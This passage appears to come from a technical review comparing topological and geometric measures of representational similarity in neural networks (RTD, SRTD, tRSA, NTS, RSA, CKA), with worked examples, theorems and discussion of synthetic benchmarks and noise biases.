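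The 0.9 quantile is also a poor guide to the length of a tree, because it reflects the large distances while the tree mostly uses the smallest ones. Suppose 1,000 inputs are all equally far apart in one representation. Their distances are 1 after scaling, and the tree has length 999. In a second representation, the inputs form ten tight clusters of 100, with distance 1 between clusters and almost 0 within them, so the tree's length is about 9. A third representation also has ten tight clusters, but each contains ten inputs from every cluster of the second.

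RTD-lite is about 495 between the first and second representations, but only about 9 between the second and third. Going from no clusters to ten therefore counts 55 times as much as completely disagreeing about which inputs belong together. This happens because RTD-lite can't exceed the average length of the two representations' trees, and tightly clustered representations have short trees. SRTD-lite gives 990 and 99, a smaller imbalance, because the maximum graph breaks the inputs into the 100 groups that both representations keep together. This is also relevant to a synthetic test in which Wang and Hu found that RTD-lite fell as the number of clusters grew, while SRTD-lite rose as expected.

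As with RTD, a single input that drifts far away in one representation can dominate the sums. The maximum graph's tree must include an edge to this input, however long, so SRTD-lite grows by as much as RTD-lite does in the direction that starts from that representation. To avoid this, Wang and Hu proposed Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), which compares the order of distances or merge thresholds rather than adding up lengths.

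## Measures that use the order of distances

RSA avoids the problem of scale because it uses only the ranks of the distances. However, it uses every pair of inputs, and in most samples only a small share of the pairs are close neighbours. Two newer measures start from RSA and discard some of the information about distances. Topological representational similarity analysis (tRSA) flattens the differences among the shortest distances and among the longest. NTS keeps only the pairs that form an edge in at least one of the two minimum spanning trees.

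### Flattening short and long distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, developed tRSA to match brain regions between people and layers between networks. They suspected that long distances reveal little about what a region computes. Once a region distinguishes two images perfectly, moving their representations further apart adds nothing, so these distances may vary from person to person for no functional reason. Short distances are also a problem, because measurement noise can easily reverse their order.

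tRSA therefore sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u and replaces each distance d by

GT(d) = 0 if d ≤ l, (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u, and 1 if d ≥ u.

The thresholds are quantiles of the representation's distances, so l = 0.4 makes the shortest 40 percent equal. In their experiments, Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced the distances with their ranks before applying the transform, so that only the order mattered. They then took the Euclidean distance between the transformed matrices. Apart from ties, all ranked matrices contain the same set of values, so this distance gives the same similarity ranking of representation pairs as correlating the matrices' entries.

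When the lower threshold l is 0 and the upper threshold u is the maximum distance, no distances are flattened and the method is ordinary RSA. As l and u approach each other, each entry in the distance matrix becomes 0 or 1, showing only whether two inputs are neighbours. These entries describe the graph that the Vietoris–Rips filtration builds at a single threshold. Low thresholds separate only the closest pairs from the rest, and high thresholds separate only the most distant pairs.

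The four-point representations X = (0, 1, 10, 11), Y = (0, 4, 7, 11) and Z = (0, 10, 1, 11) show the effect. Suppose l and u are at ranks 2 and 4 of the six distances. With the input pairs in the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, the entries become (0, 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0) for X and (0.25, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.25) for Y. Their correlation is 0.84, almost the same as the RSA score of 0.82. For X and Z, the RSA score is −0.09, but the correlation after flattening is −0.66. Inputs 1 and 4 are the most distant pair in both X and Z. This agreement has a lot of weight in RSA, but after flattening the pair counts no more than any other long distance.

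A single cut-off between ranks 3 and 4 has a stronger effect, because X and Y then have the same pairs of neighbours (1–2, 2–3 and 3–4) and a score of exactly 1.

### Paths through the neighbourhood graph

Lin and Kriegeskorte also proposed a variant that measures the distance between two inputs along a chain of neighbours. It connects every pair of inputs closer than u with an edge whose length is their flattened distance. The distance between any two inputs is then the length of the shortest path between them, or infinite if no path exists. The matrix of these distances replaces the original one in the comparison.

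Four artificial curves, each sampled at 40 points, illustrate the difference. Two were figures of eight, one flat and one bent, whose strands met in the middle to form two loops. The other two, also one flat and one bent, had a tiny displacement that kept the strands apart, leaving only one loop. The original distance matrices mostly grouped the curves by whether they were flat or bent. Flattening with l = 0 and u = 0.075 made the matrices sensitive to both bending and the number of loops, and with path lengths the number of loops became dominant. Joining the strands creates a shortcut that shortens the paths between many pairs of points but hardly changes any direct distance.

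The example was built to make this point, so it doesn't show how often such crossings occur in trained networks. The path lengths also depend on which other inputs are in the sample, because adding one input can create a shortcut between two distant parts of the point cloud.

### Recognizing layers and brain regions

In a more realistic test, Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. They presented 62 images of faces, objects and places to every copy. Each copy in turn served as a simulated brain. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to its distances and matched each of its layers to the layer whose matrix, averaged over the other nine copies, was closest. A match was correct if it identified the layer that had generated the data.

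The pairs of thresholds came from five zones, with ten sampled from each. In one zone the matrices stayed close to those of ordinary RSA, and in another they were almost binary. Both thresholds were low in the third zone and high in the fourth, and the fifth zone lay in the middle.

With σ below 0.2, the nearly binary matrices identified layers about as well as those close to RSA, with no significant difference. At σ = 0.2 and above, the matrices close to RSA did significantly better. This contradicts the expectation that flattening would protect the comparison against noise. It may be because 62 images give 1,891 distances, and independent errors in so many distances largely average out, so flattening would remove more signal than noise.

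In the path-based variant, accuracy fell sharply as l rose, while changing u had little effect. A higher l sets more edges to length zero, and any path made only of these edges also has length zero.

The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 people viewed the same 62 images in an fMRI scanner. Lin and Kriegeskorte used eight regions, from primary visual cortex to the anterior temporal lobe. They held out one person at a time and matched each of that person's regions to the closest regional average of the other 23. The most accurate setting was l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, which ignores differences among the shortest 40 percent of distances and among the longest 35 percent.

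Even so, the nearly binary matrices did not differ significantly from those close to RSA (p = 0.43). Only the zone with two low thresholds did significantly worse, with p-values of about 0.005 against each of these two groups and 0.045 against the middle zone. Five zones allow ten comparisons, so the p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence. The result for the best single setting is also weak evidence, because the search used the same data to choose the setting and to measure its accuracy. Lin and Kriegeskorte warn about this kind of selection and ask researchers to report any search for thresholds in full.

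tRSA therefore matched RSA but did not beat it, and Lin and Kriegeskorte say that their results don't support replacing geometric comparisons with topological ones in general. They take the match as evidence that the middle distances contain most of what distinguishes one region from another. That seems plausible, though a non-significant difference among 24 people doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good.

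One good reason to use tRSA is that some theories predict only a topology. For example, a theory may predict that a visual area arranges striped patterns in a circle according to their orientation. Many different distance matrices are compatible with a circle, so RSA has no single matrix to test. But the circle alone would miss an important difference in precision if the area represents horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than slanted ones.

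### Ranking the edges of two trees

NTS retains far fewer distances. Wang and Hu build the minimum spanning tree of each representation and collect the edges of both,

C = E_w ∪ E_w̃,

where E_w and E_w̃ are the two sets of edges. C contains between n − 1 and 2(n − 1) pairs of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, that is at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs that RSA would use.

The first version, NTS-E, is Spearman's rank correlation of the distances on these pairs:

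NTS-E(w, w̃) = corr(ranks of the wᵢⱼ, ranks of the w̃ᵢⱼ), over all pairs (i, j) in C.

The second version, NTS-M, replaces the distances with merge thresholds. Let m_w(i, j) be the threshold at which inputs i and j first belong to the same cluster, which is the length of the longest edge on the path between them in the tree of w. Then

NTS-M(w, w̃) = corr(ranks of the m_w(i, j), ranks of the m_w̃(i, j)), over the same pairs.

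The merge threshold equals the distance for an edge of w's own tree, but it may be much smaller for a pair that comes only from the other tree, because other inputs can connect the two at a smaller threshold. The two versions are therefore the same whenever both trees have the same edges.

Both scores are correlations, so they lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the distances of one representation by a positive constant, or stretching them unevenly without changing their order, leaves the choice of tree edges and the order of the merge thresholds unchanged. NTS therefore needs no division by the 0.9 quantile. It also limits the influence of an input that drifts far away, because the edges to this input can only move to the top ranks, whereas in RTD they can produce an interval of any length.

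NTS-E also takes little compute, since it needs two trees and no minimum or maximum graph. It was faster than RTD-lite and SRTD-lite in Wang and Hu's timing test.

### What a perfect score means

Wang and Hu prove that NTS-M is 1 exactly when the merge thresholds of the pairs in C have the same order in both representations, including ties. The theorem excludes the case where all thresholds in one representation are equal, because the correlation is then undefined. At any threshold, the pairs in C that have already merged connect exactly the inputs that are in the same cluster. If the order is the same, both representations therefore pass through the same sequence of clusterings, from n separate inputs to a single cluster.

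A second theorem is that NTS-E = 1 implies NTS-M = 1. Kruskal's algorithm uses only the order of the distances, and C contains both trees. If the distances on C have the same order in both representations, and the algorithm breaks ties in the same way, it selects the same tree for both. C then consists of that one tree, where each edge's distance equals its merge threshold.

The converse is false, and three inputs are enough for a counterexample. In the first representation, inputs 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. The second representation is the same except that inputs 1 and 2 swap positions.

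| Pair | Distance in w | Distance in w̃ | Merge threshold in w | Merge threshold in w̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both representations, inputs 1 and 2 merge at threshold 1 and input 3 joins them at threshold 2, so NTS-M is 1. But input 3 joins through input 2 in the first representation and through input 1 in the second. The distances are ranked (1, 2, 3) in the first and (1, 3, 2) in the second, so NTS-E is 0.5.

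Wang and Hu's counterexample with four inputs contains an error. They state that inputs 3 and 4 merge last, at threshold 10, in both representations, but input 2 already connects them at threshold 8 in the first and 7 in the second. The edge 3–4 is therefore in neither tree. The NTS-M of their example is about −0.06 instead of 1. The theorem is still correct, as the example with three inputs shows.

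### Opposite orders and small differences

X and Y have the same tree, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The edge lengths are 1, 9 and 1 in X and 4, 3 and 4 in Y, so their ranks are (1.5, 3, 1.5) and (2.5, 1, 2.5). These orders are exactly opposite, and both versions of NTS equal −1.

| Pair | RSA | tRSA, thresholds at ranks 2 and 4 | NTS-E | NTS-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.82 | 0.84 | −1 | −1 |
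| X and Z | −0.09 | −0.66 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Y and Z | 0.09 | −0.47 | −0.67 | −0.41 |

NTS-M places X closer to Z than to Y, although X groups the four photographs by species and Z groups them by setting. CCA, CKA and RSA all give the opposite result. Ties strongly affect NTS-M with so few inputs, so one shouldn't expect the same reversal in large samples. Still, the example shows that using the correspondence between inputs doesn't guarantee a low score when two representations group those inputs differently.

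Ranks also discard how much two distances differ. If we move the two middle points of Y outwards by half a unit, to (0, 3.5, 7.5, 11), the gaps become 3.5, 4 and 3.5. These have the same order as the gaps of X, so both versions of NTS jump from −1 to 1. CKA with X rises only from 0.83 to 0.89, and RTD without quantile scaling falls from 6 to 5.

Among thousands of inputs, a few such reversals hardly matter. But if many tree edges have nearly the same length, as can easily happen with high-dimensional activations, small random differences may determine much of the order of the edges. RTD would instead count these differences at their actual size.

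### Zero is not the baseline

Unrelated representations can have an NTS far below 0, even though a score of 0 suggests no relation. If we shuffle the inputs of a large sample, the two trees share only about two edges on average. An edge of the first tree joins inputs that are close in the first representation but are an arbitrary pair in the second, where they are usually farther apart than inputs joined by an edge of the second tree. In the extreme case, every edge of each tree is shorter, in that tree's own representation, than every edge of the other tree. If the order is otherwise random, NTS-E is about −0.75. The value for real layers depends on how much the two trees' edge lengths overlap within each representation.

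Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that no raw similarity score can be interpreted without a chance baseline. They estimate this baseline by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one representation and recomputing the score. With CKA, for example, the baseline rises as layers become wider relative to the number of inputs. The same procedure could estimate the NTS value expected by chance for a given pair of layers. NTS scores have a fixed range, but comparing them across studies still requires this baseline.

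After correcting for chance, Gröger and colleagues found that vision and language models have similar neighbourhoods, but not similar distances between neighbours. This matters for NTS because most tree edges are short, so when two trees share nearly all their edges, the score depends on the order of these local distances. In the extreme case of X and Y, the trees are identical but the score is −1.

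In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) proposed a form of RSA that can be restricted to pairs of close neighbours. A pair is included if either input is among the k nearest neighbours of the other in at least one model. Unlike NTS, this method keeps each pair's rank from the full set of distances.

In an artificial example with 20 points in five classes, ordinary RSA was still 0.93 after the points were permuted within each class, but the nearest-neighbour score was −0.16. Across 16 language models, the average score was about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.53 for all pairs.

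Part of this gap may come from how pairs are selected. A pair selected because it is very close in one model will usually be less close in the other, which lowers the correlation even if the models agree equally well at all distances. The same effect produces the −0.75 for unrelated trees. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern when they replaced the cut-off with weights that decline smoothly with distance in both models, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. NTS selects pairs in a similar way, so a low score may overstate how much two representations disagree.

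### Loops, training and standardization

NTS does not detect loops. Suppose one representation arranges its inputs in a ring with slightly unequal gaps. Its minimum spanning tree includes every gap except the longest. If a second representation cuts the ring at that gap and straightens it into a line with the same spacing, its minimum spanning tree has the same edges and edge lengths. Both versions of NTS are 1, although only the first representation has a loop.

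*Context Is King* (2026) reports informative loops of this kind in language models. When the prompt arranged arbitrary tokens in a cycle, the longest loop interval was about 8 to 11 times as long as for random points. For tokens arranged in a tree, the ratio was 2.0 in one model and 4.7 in another. RSA also reflected the cycle, correlating at 0.93 across eight models with how cleanly the points formed a ring when projected onto their principal components. The full distance matrix therefore contains information about the ring that NTS discards by keeping only tree edges.

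NTS also can't serve as a training loss, as Wang and Hu acknowledge. Moving an input slightly usually changes neither the ranks nor the trees, so the score stays constant and provides no gradient, and when the score does change, it jumps. RTD and SRTD add up lengths that vary continuously with the positions of the inputs, so researchers can use them to train autoencoders.

NTS may depend on how the activations are prepared. On language models, Wang and Hu obtained surprisingly low scores until they standardized each neuron to mean 0 and variance 1, a step they describe as crucial. Standardization can change the order of the distances, so it can affect NTS even though NTS ranks them. It also makes the whole procedure sensitive to rotation, because rotating the activations before standardizing them generally gives different distances. And it gives every neuron the same variance, even those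 whose activations hardly vary, which removes the differences in scale that Kornblith and colleagues considered important.

### Is merge order topological?

Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that tRSA computes no "true topological descriptor" such as a barcode. They also criticize ordinary RSA. In one simulation, they placed 1,000 points on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which has two independent loops, and then flattened it into a ring, which has only one. The RSA score between the two shapes was 0.986.

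Brown and Farivar instead compare the barcodes of the two representations. Using responses to 92 images, they found significant differences between humans and monkeys in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001), whereas earlier work with RSA had emphasized what the two species share. However, they compare barcodes using the bottleneck distance, which can't distinguish X from Z. Their method therefore adds information about loops but discards which inputs form them.

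Their objection to tRSA seems right for the flattened matrices. tRSA compares two binary matrices entry by entry, so it gives the same weight to an additional edge that merges two large clusters as to one that connects two inputs inside a dense cluster. It does this even though each matrix determines the whole Vietoris–Rips complex at its threshold, including its clusters and loops. The path-based variant can more fairly be called topological, since an edge that opens a shortcut affects many of its entries.

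NTS-M is more closely tied to topology than NTS-E. Its merge thresholds are the end points of the intervals in the dimension-0 barcode, and it also takes into account which inputs merge. A score of 1 guarantees that both representations produce the same sequence of clusterings. When an edge belongs to only one tree, NTS-E uses the direct distance between its two inputs in the other representation, even though clusters may not merge at that distance there. In practice, NTS-E is RSA on a selected set of pairs, and the theorem links it to the merge order only when the score is exactly 1.

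NTS-M counts as topological in dimension 0 by the usual standard of this field. Under a stricter standard it arguably does not, because topology studies properties that survive stretching. Stretching turns X into Y without changing the order of the points, yet NTS gives this pair the lowest possible score. The stricter standard would also rule out RTD and barcodes, which depend on distances. "Comparison of single-linkage hierarchies" would be a more precise description of NTS-M, and it doesn't suggest any sensitivity to loops.

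## Why topological scores and alignment scores disagree

For X = (0, 1, 10, 11) and Y = (0, 4, 7, 11), CCA is 0.91, CKA is 0.83 and RSA is 0.82, but both versions of NTS are −1. CKA, RSA and NTS can all start from the same two distance matrices, so their disagreement must come from how they use the distances.

### Which distances count

CKA compares tables of dot products, but with Euclidean distances these follow from w alone. For centered X,

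(XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ = −½ (wᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + r),

where rᵢ is the mean of the squared distances in row i and r is the mean over the whole matrix. CKA therefore compares all the squared distances, each relative to the averages for its two inputs. Because of the squares, inputs far from the centre have the most influence. The CKA of X and Y is 74²/(101 × 65), and inputs 1 and 4 alone contribute 60.5 of the 74. These two inputs have the same positions in both representations, which keeps the score high although the gaps between neighbours are 1, 9 and 1 in X and 4, 3 and 4 in Y.

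RTD-lite depends on the edge lengths of minimum spanning trees. For 500 inputs, each representation's tree uses 499 of the 124,750 pairwise distances. The other distances can change without affecting the tree, unless one becomes short enough to replace one of its edges.

Suppose the 500 inputs form ten clusters of 50. About 90 percent of pairs are then between different clusters, so CKA depends mostly on how the clusters are arranged. Only 9 of the 499 tree edges run between clusters. These nine may be long, but they measure only how far each cluster is from a nearby one. The other 490 edges measure the spacing of inputs within clusters, which hardly affects CKA if the clusters are tight.

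### Stretching, bending and reordering

CCA and topological scores can disagree when one representation is a stretched copy of the other. For example, four inputs might lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 in the first representation, while the second stretches that square tenfold in one direction. All the canonical correlations are 1, because stretching is an invertible linear map. However, the inputs form a single cluster from threshold 1 onwards in the first representation, while in the second they form two pairs that merge only at threshold 10.

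Stretching the square tenfold does change CKA. After centering, XᵀX has diagonal entries 1 and 1, YᵀY has 100 and 1, and YᵀX has 10 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The score is (100 + 1)/(√2 × √10,001) = 0.71. But a thousandfold stretch would lower CKA only to 0.707, since the long direction already accounts for nearly all the variance.

CKA can also fall while RTD-lite does not change. This happens in the earlier example of four evenly spaced inputs that lie on a line in two different orders. It also happens when the ring, here with many evenly spaced inputs, is cut and straightened. Only the two inputs at the cut lose a neighbour.

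| Pair of representations | CCA | CKA | RTD-lite, without quantile scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.91 | 0.83 | 6 |
| Square and stretched square | 1 | 0.71 | 4.5 |
| Line and reordered line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring and straightened ring | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 |

The first two rows show changes in clustering that CCA and CKA partly or wholly miss. In the last two, RTD-lite is zero although the positions of the inputs have changed a great deal. Topological measures and CKA can therefore each miss changes that the other detects.

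In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) use a score based on each input's nearest neighbour instead of CKA or SVCCA. They argue that CKA and SVCCA capture correspondences that a linear transformation can express, and so don't suit representations that lie on strongly curved surfaces, a limitation the ring illustrates. This is a good reason to avoid them if only neighbourhoods matter. But if a later layer has to separate opposite sides of the ring with a linear boundary, straightening the ring changes what that layer can do, and a low CKA is informative.

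NTS can also be lower or higher than CKA. It is −1 for X and Y, but in an example from Wang and Hu, it is 1 for two layouts with a CKA of about 0.68 because their clusters merge in exactly the same order.

### A limit on the disagreement

RTD-lite cannot be large if all the distances are nearly the same in both representations. Let ε be the largest absolute difference between wᵢⱼ and w̃ᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs, after quantile scaling. Then the smaller of the two distances is always at least wᵢⱼ − ε.

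Take the minimum spanning tree of the minimum graph and measure its n − 1 edges in w instead. Each edge becomes longer by at most ε, so the whole tree becomes longer by at most (n − 1)ε. The shortest tree of w can't be longer than this one, which gives

MST(w) ≤ MST(min(w, w̃)) + (n − 1)ε.

Since RTD-lite is the difference between the two tree lengths,

RTD-lite(w, w̃) ≤ (n − 1)ε.

The limit is half as large for the average of both directions. Each edge of the minimum graph's tree has the same length in at least one of the two representations, so its interval has length zero in the direction that starts from that representation. Each edge therefore contributes to at most one direction, and by at most ε. For X and Y without scaling, the largest change is 6, for inputs 2 and 3, so the limit is 3 × 6/2 = 9. The score is 6.

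A similar argument gives an upper bound of (n − 1)ε for SRTD-lite, because the maximum graph exceeds the minimum graph by at most ε at every pair. In the full R-Cross-Barcode, no interval can be longer than ε, because once the threshold has risen by ε, w contains every edge and triangle that the minimum graph had before. But the number of loops can exceed n − 1, so the (n − 1)ε bound on the sum of interval lengths doesn't apply to RTD. NTS has no such bound, since a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly equal edges.

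If two representations have almost identical scaled distances, they must be similar under both CKA and RTD-lite. However, the bound on RTD-lite includes a factor of n − 1, so it grows with the number of inputs. With 500 inputs, differences of 0.02 in the scaled distances allow an average RTD-lite of up to 5, while CKA would hardly change. A high RTD-lite score can therefore come from hundreds of negligible differences along the tree.

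A small ε guarantees a small RTD-lite, but the reordered line and the straightened ring show that RTD-lite can also be small when ε is large.

### Clusters and rings

The main evidence that topological measures are more sensitive comes from artificial data whose shape is known. Barannikov and colleagues drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. They split the points into 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 or 12 clusters, moved the clusters to evenly spaced positions on a circle of radius 10, and compared each result with the original cloud. In their view, a good score should show a larger difference as the number of clusters increases.

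They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the seven comparisons in the expected order and −1 if they reverse it completely. A second test started with 500 points on a circle, which they moved onto one to five concentric rings with radii between 0.5 and 1.5. They compared the five-ring version with all five versions, including itself. Tulchinskii and colleagues later added RTD-lite.

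| Measure | Correlation with number of clusters | Correlation in the ring test |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RTD-lite | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |

Seven comparisons form 21 pairs, so CKA's correlation of 0.23 means it put 13 pairs in the expected order and 8 in the opposite order. Using a Gaussian kernel didn't help, as CKA's correlations at three kernel widths were 0.23, 0.04 and 0.14. Topological measures can also do badly. Barannikov and colleagues tested a topological training loss that Moor and colleagues had introduced for autoencoders in 2020, and its correlation was −0.52.

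Wang and Hu repeated the cluster test with their own measures. NTS and SRTD followed the expected trend, while RSA behaved much like CKA. The RSA result supports the explanation above. RSA uses ranks instead of squared distances, so the squares can't be the only cause of CKA's behaviour, but both measures use all pairs of inputs.

The ring test is weaker evidence because its five comparisons form only ten pairs, and four of those include the comparison of the five rings with themselves, which any reasonable measure should rate as most similar. RTD also did no better than IMD, which doesn't use the pairing between inputs. Each put one of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

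The test also provides little evidence about loops, because RTD-lite ignores them but did as well as RTD. If the five rings are evenly spaced, neighbouring rings are 0.25 apart, while neighbouring points on the same ring are on average 0.03 to 0.09 apart. Most of each ring therefore joins up before it connects to the next ring, so a measure can detect the rings as clusters.

CKA changes little here because the points move towards or away from the centre but keep their direction from it. CKA between five evenly spaced rings and a single ring of radius 1 is about 0.89 when each ring has equally many points in every direction.

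### Should the score rise with the number of clusters?

RTD-lite ranked the cluster comparisons in exactly the reverse of the expected order. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that clusters on a circle come closer to forming a single cluster as their number grows. They take the perfect negative correlation as evidence that RTD-lite detects the change, but they don't expect it to be more sensitive than RTD and say its main benefit is speed. Wang and Hu instead call the result an "anomalous, inverted trend" and conclude that a robust measure needs the maximum graph.

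The geometry partly supports the first explanation. The centres are 20 apart with two clusters, but neighbouring centres are only 5.2 apart with twelve. If each of the 300 points were its own group, neighbouring points would be 0.2 apart around the circle and would form a single cluster again. So adding groups can't keep increasing the difference from the original cloud in every respect.

The gaps between clusters account for little of the RTD score. After quantile scaling, the single edge that bridges two clusters has a length of at most about 1, but in Wang and Hu's test with two clusters, the two directions of RTD differed by 13.1. Most of that difference comes from the short edges.

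The 0.9 quantile is about 3 for the original cloud and about 20 for the split clouds, so after scaling, the same small gap between two neighbours is nearly seven times as long in the original as in a split one. Nearly 300 of these differences add up to far more than the one long edge.

The short edges also explain the fall. If the groups are random subsets of the cloud, each of two groups has 150 points and each of twelve has only 25, spread over the same area. Neighbours are farther apart in the smaller groups, so the split cloud's tree becomes longer and its total length approaches that of the original cloud's tree. The length of a tree connecting points scattered over a fixed area grows roughly with the square root of their number, so the combined length of the trees within the groups should increase about 2.4-fold between two groups and twelve.

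Wang and Hu's figures fit this account. With twelve clusters, the difference between the two directions was only 7.7, about what random groups would produce. If each group had been one region of the original cloud, the difference would have shrunk much less. RTD-lite therefore seems to have fallen mainly because of scaling and sample density.

RTD differs from RTD-lite only by the contribution of loops. RTD-lite falls as the number of clusters rises, so RTD's increase, and therefore its perfect result on the clusters test, must come entirely from loops. These loops appear only when both representations are combined. They arise because any two groups contain several pairs of inputs that were neighbours in the original cloud. The minimum graph keeps these pairs close, and two such links between the same groups can close a loop.

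The rise in SRTD-lite is easier to interpret. It comes from the maximum graph, which joins inputs directly only if they are close in both representations. Two neighbours from the original cloud fall in different groups with probability about 1/2 if there are two groups, and about 11/12 if there are twelve. Adding groups therefore separates more of the original neighbours, and in this sense it does make the representations more different.

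CKA measures something different. If the groups are random, a group's position on the circle is unrelated to where its members were in the original cloud. By a rough calculation, CKA is then about 0.02 with two groups and 0.03 with twelve, and random variation between draws is about as large as this difference. The order of the scores looks chaotic because they are all close to zero. These low scores are arguably correct, since the layouts are almost unrelated to the original at every number of clusters.

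The cluster count is therefore only one possible standard. The difference grows when measured by separated neighbours, shrinks when measured by the gap between clusters, and stays nearly constant when measured by the positions of individual inputs. The test shows that CKA isn't suited to tracking how finely a cloud has split up, but not that CKA fails to detect the split. Because the cluster count was chosen in advance as the standard, the correlation favours measures that depend on it.

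### Layouts of handwritten digits

In a second experiment, Barannikov and colleagues used real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They applied UMAP, a method for laying out high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Its main setting is the number of neighbours it considers for each point. Low values produce crisp clusters, and higher values give more weight to the overall arrangement, so clusters overlap more. The researchers made layouts with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 neighbours and compared all five with one another.

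RTD increased steadily as the numbers of neighbours used for the layouts moved further apart. CKA rated the layouts for 10 and 200 neighbours as closer to each other than the layout for 10 was to the one for 20, or the layout for 200 to the one for 100. Tulchinskii and colleagues found the same steady increase with RTD-lite, and Wang and Hu found it with NTS and SRTD-lite. RSA again resembled CKA.

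The topological measures that agree all depend on similar short connections, so their agreement is less impressive than it may seem. CKA probably differs because a two-dimensional layout has few large clusters, and their positions determine most of the score. If a new setting makes the clusters of fours and sevens swap places, CKA may fall sharply even though nearly every image keeps its neighbours. Only a few of the tree's long edges change.

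This counts against CKA if the positions of the clusters are meaningless. People who use UMAP to find groups of similar images usually care more about the groups than about their positions, so RTD is the better guide for them. Establishing that the layouts really change gradually would also require several layouts made with the same setting but different random seeds. If CKA varied as much between these layouts as between settings, it would be responding to arbitrary placement.

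### Objections to CKA

All these artificial tests used hundreds of points with two coordinates each. Neural network layers often have more neurons than the comparison has inputs, which creates a different problem for CKA, because it can then be high for unrelated representations.

Suppose two layers of p neurons each contain nothing but independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The dot product of an input with itself is about p, while the dot products of different inputs average zero. The diagonals of both tables are therefore large and nearly constant. They resemble each other for this reason alone, and they raise the cosine between the tables. For n inputs, CKA is roughly

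p / (p + n).

With 500 inputs, this is 0.51 for layers of 512 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 4,096. With 5,000 inputs, it falls to 0.09 for layers of 512 neurons.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) examines centered kernel alignment (CKA) in comparisons of networks with brain recordings, where neurons usually far outnumber the inputs. It reports scores for correctly matched data, shuffled brain data and random data. Standard CKA made several layers of a network appear similarly aligned with the recordings, but a corrected version showed that these scores were spurious.

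The correction is a formula Song and colleagues published in 2012. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that the bias comes from terms in which the same input occurs twice. The formula removes the diagonals and adjusts the remaining sums so that they average only over distinct inputs. Some bias remains if the neurons are a sample from a larger population, because the denominator of CKA still depends on how many neurons the researchers recorded. This matters for brain data, but less for a network layer, where one can record every neuron.

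The bias is a serious problem for uncorrected CKA on wide layers. It doesn't explain the results for clusters and rings, because with only two coordinates and 300 points, the chance level is below 0.01.

More generally, Barannikov and colleagues consider it questionable to compare layers of the same network with CKA. Their reason is that CKA comes from a statistical test of whether two variables are independent, and two layers of the same network are never independent, because the later layer is a function of the earlier one.

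This objection seems too strong. CKA measures how far the two sets of similarities agree, which is still meaningful when one layer is a function of the other, because that relationship doesn't force the score to be high. For example, if three inputs have the values −1, 0 and 1 in one layer and the next layer squares them, linear CKA is 0 although the first layer completely determines the second.

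The objection would also rule out too much, because if every input in a finite set has distinct activations, each representation of that set is a function of any other, even one from a different network.

### Noise and outliers in barcodes

Wide layers also cause problems for topological measures if every neuron adds a little independent noise, because the noise accumulates in the distances. With D neurons and noise of standard deviation σ, each squared distance increases by about 2σ²D. If two distances are 1 and 9, like the gaps in X, and the layer has 1,000 neurons with σ = 0.5, the squared distances increase by about 500. The distances become about 22.4 and 24.1, so the larger is only 8 percent greater than the smaller, when it was originally nine times as large.

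*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) analyses how this concentration of distances prevents barcodes from detecting loops and voids. It recommends replacing Euclidean distances with ones that depend on many paths between points. One is effective resistance, which treats a graph of neighbouring points as an electrical network and measures the resistance between two of them. Another compares random walks that start from each of the two points.

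RTD accepts any distance matrix, so it could also use these distances. But the paper studied holes rather than clusters, so it provides only indirect evidence about measures such as RTD-lite and NTS, which depend entirely on how clusters merge.

Noise can also make RTD-lite low for unrelated representations, which wrongly suggests that they are similar. In a random layer of 4,096 neurons, the distances among 500 inputs typically lie within about 5 percent of their average. Two unrelated layers of this kind therefore have almost the same scaled distance for every pair of inputs. Their trees have similar lengths, and the minimum graph's tree is only slightly shorter, so RTD-lite is low. CKA is high here too, but the established correction removes most of its bias. For RTD-lite, researchers would have to estimate a chance level by shuffling the inputs, as for NTS.

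Outliers affect the two kinds of measure differently. For 500 inputs in two unrelated layers of ten neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, CKA is about 0.02. If one input lies 50 units from the centre in both layers, CKA rises to about 0.56, because that input accounts for a large share of the variance in each layer. RTD-lite barely changes, because the outlier adds one long edge of similar length to both trees, and the two lengths mostly cancel.

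If the two layers are identical except that the input is an outlier in only one of them, RTD-lite can grow without limit, as described earlier. CKA isn't robust either. It falls from 1 to about 0.47, and its fixed range only makes the drop harder to notice. Comparing the scores with and without the most distant inputs would reveal both problems.

### CKA at several scales

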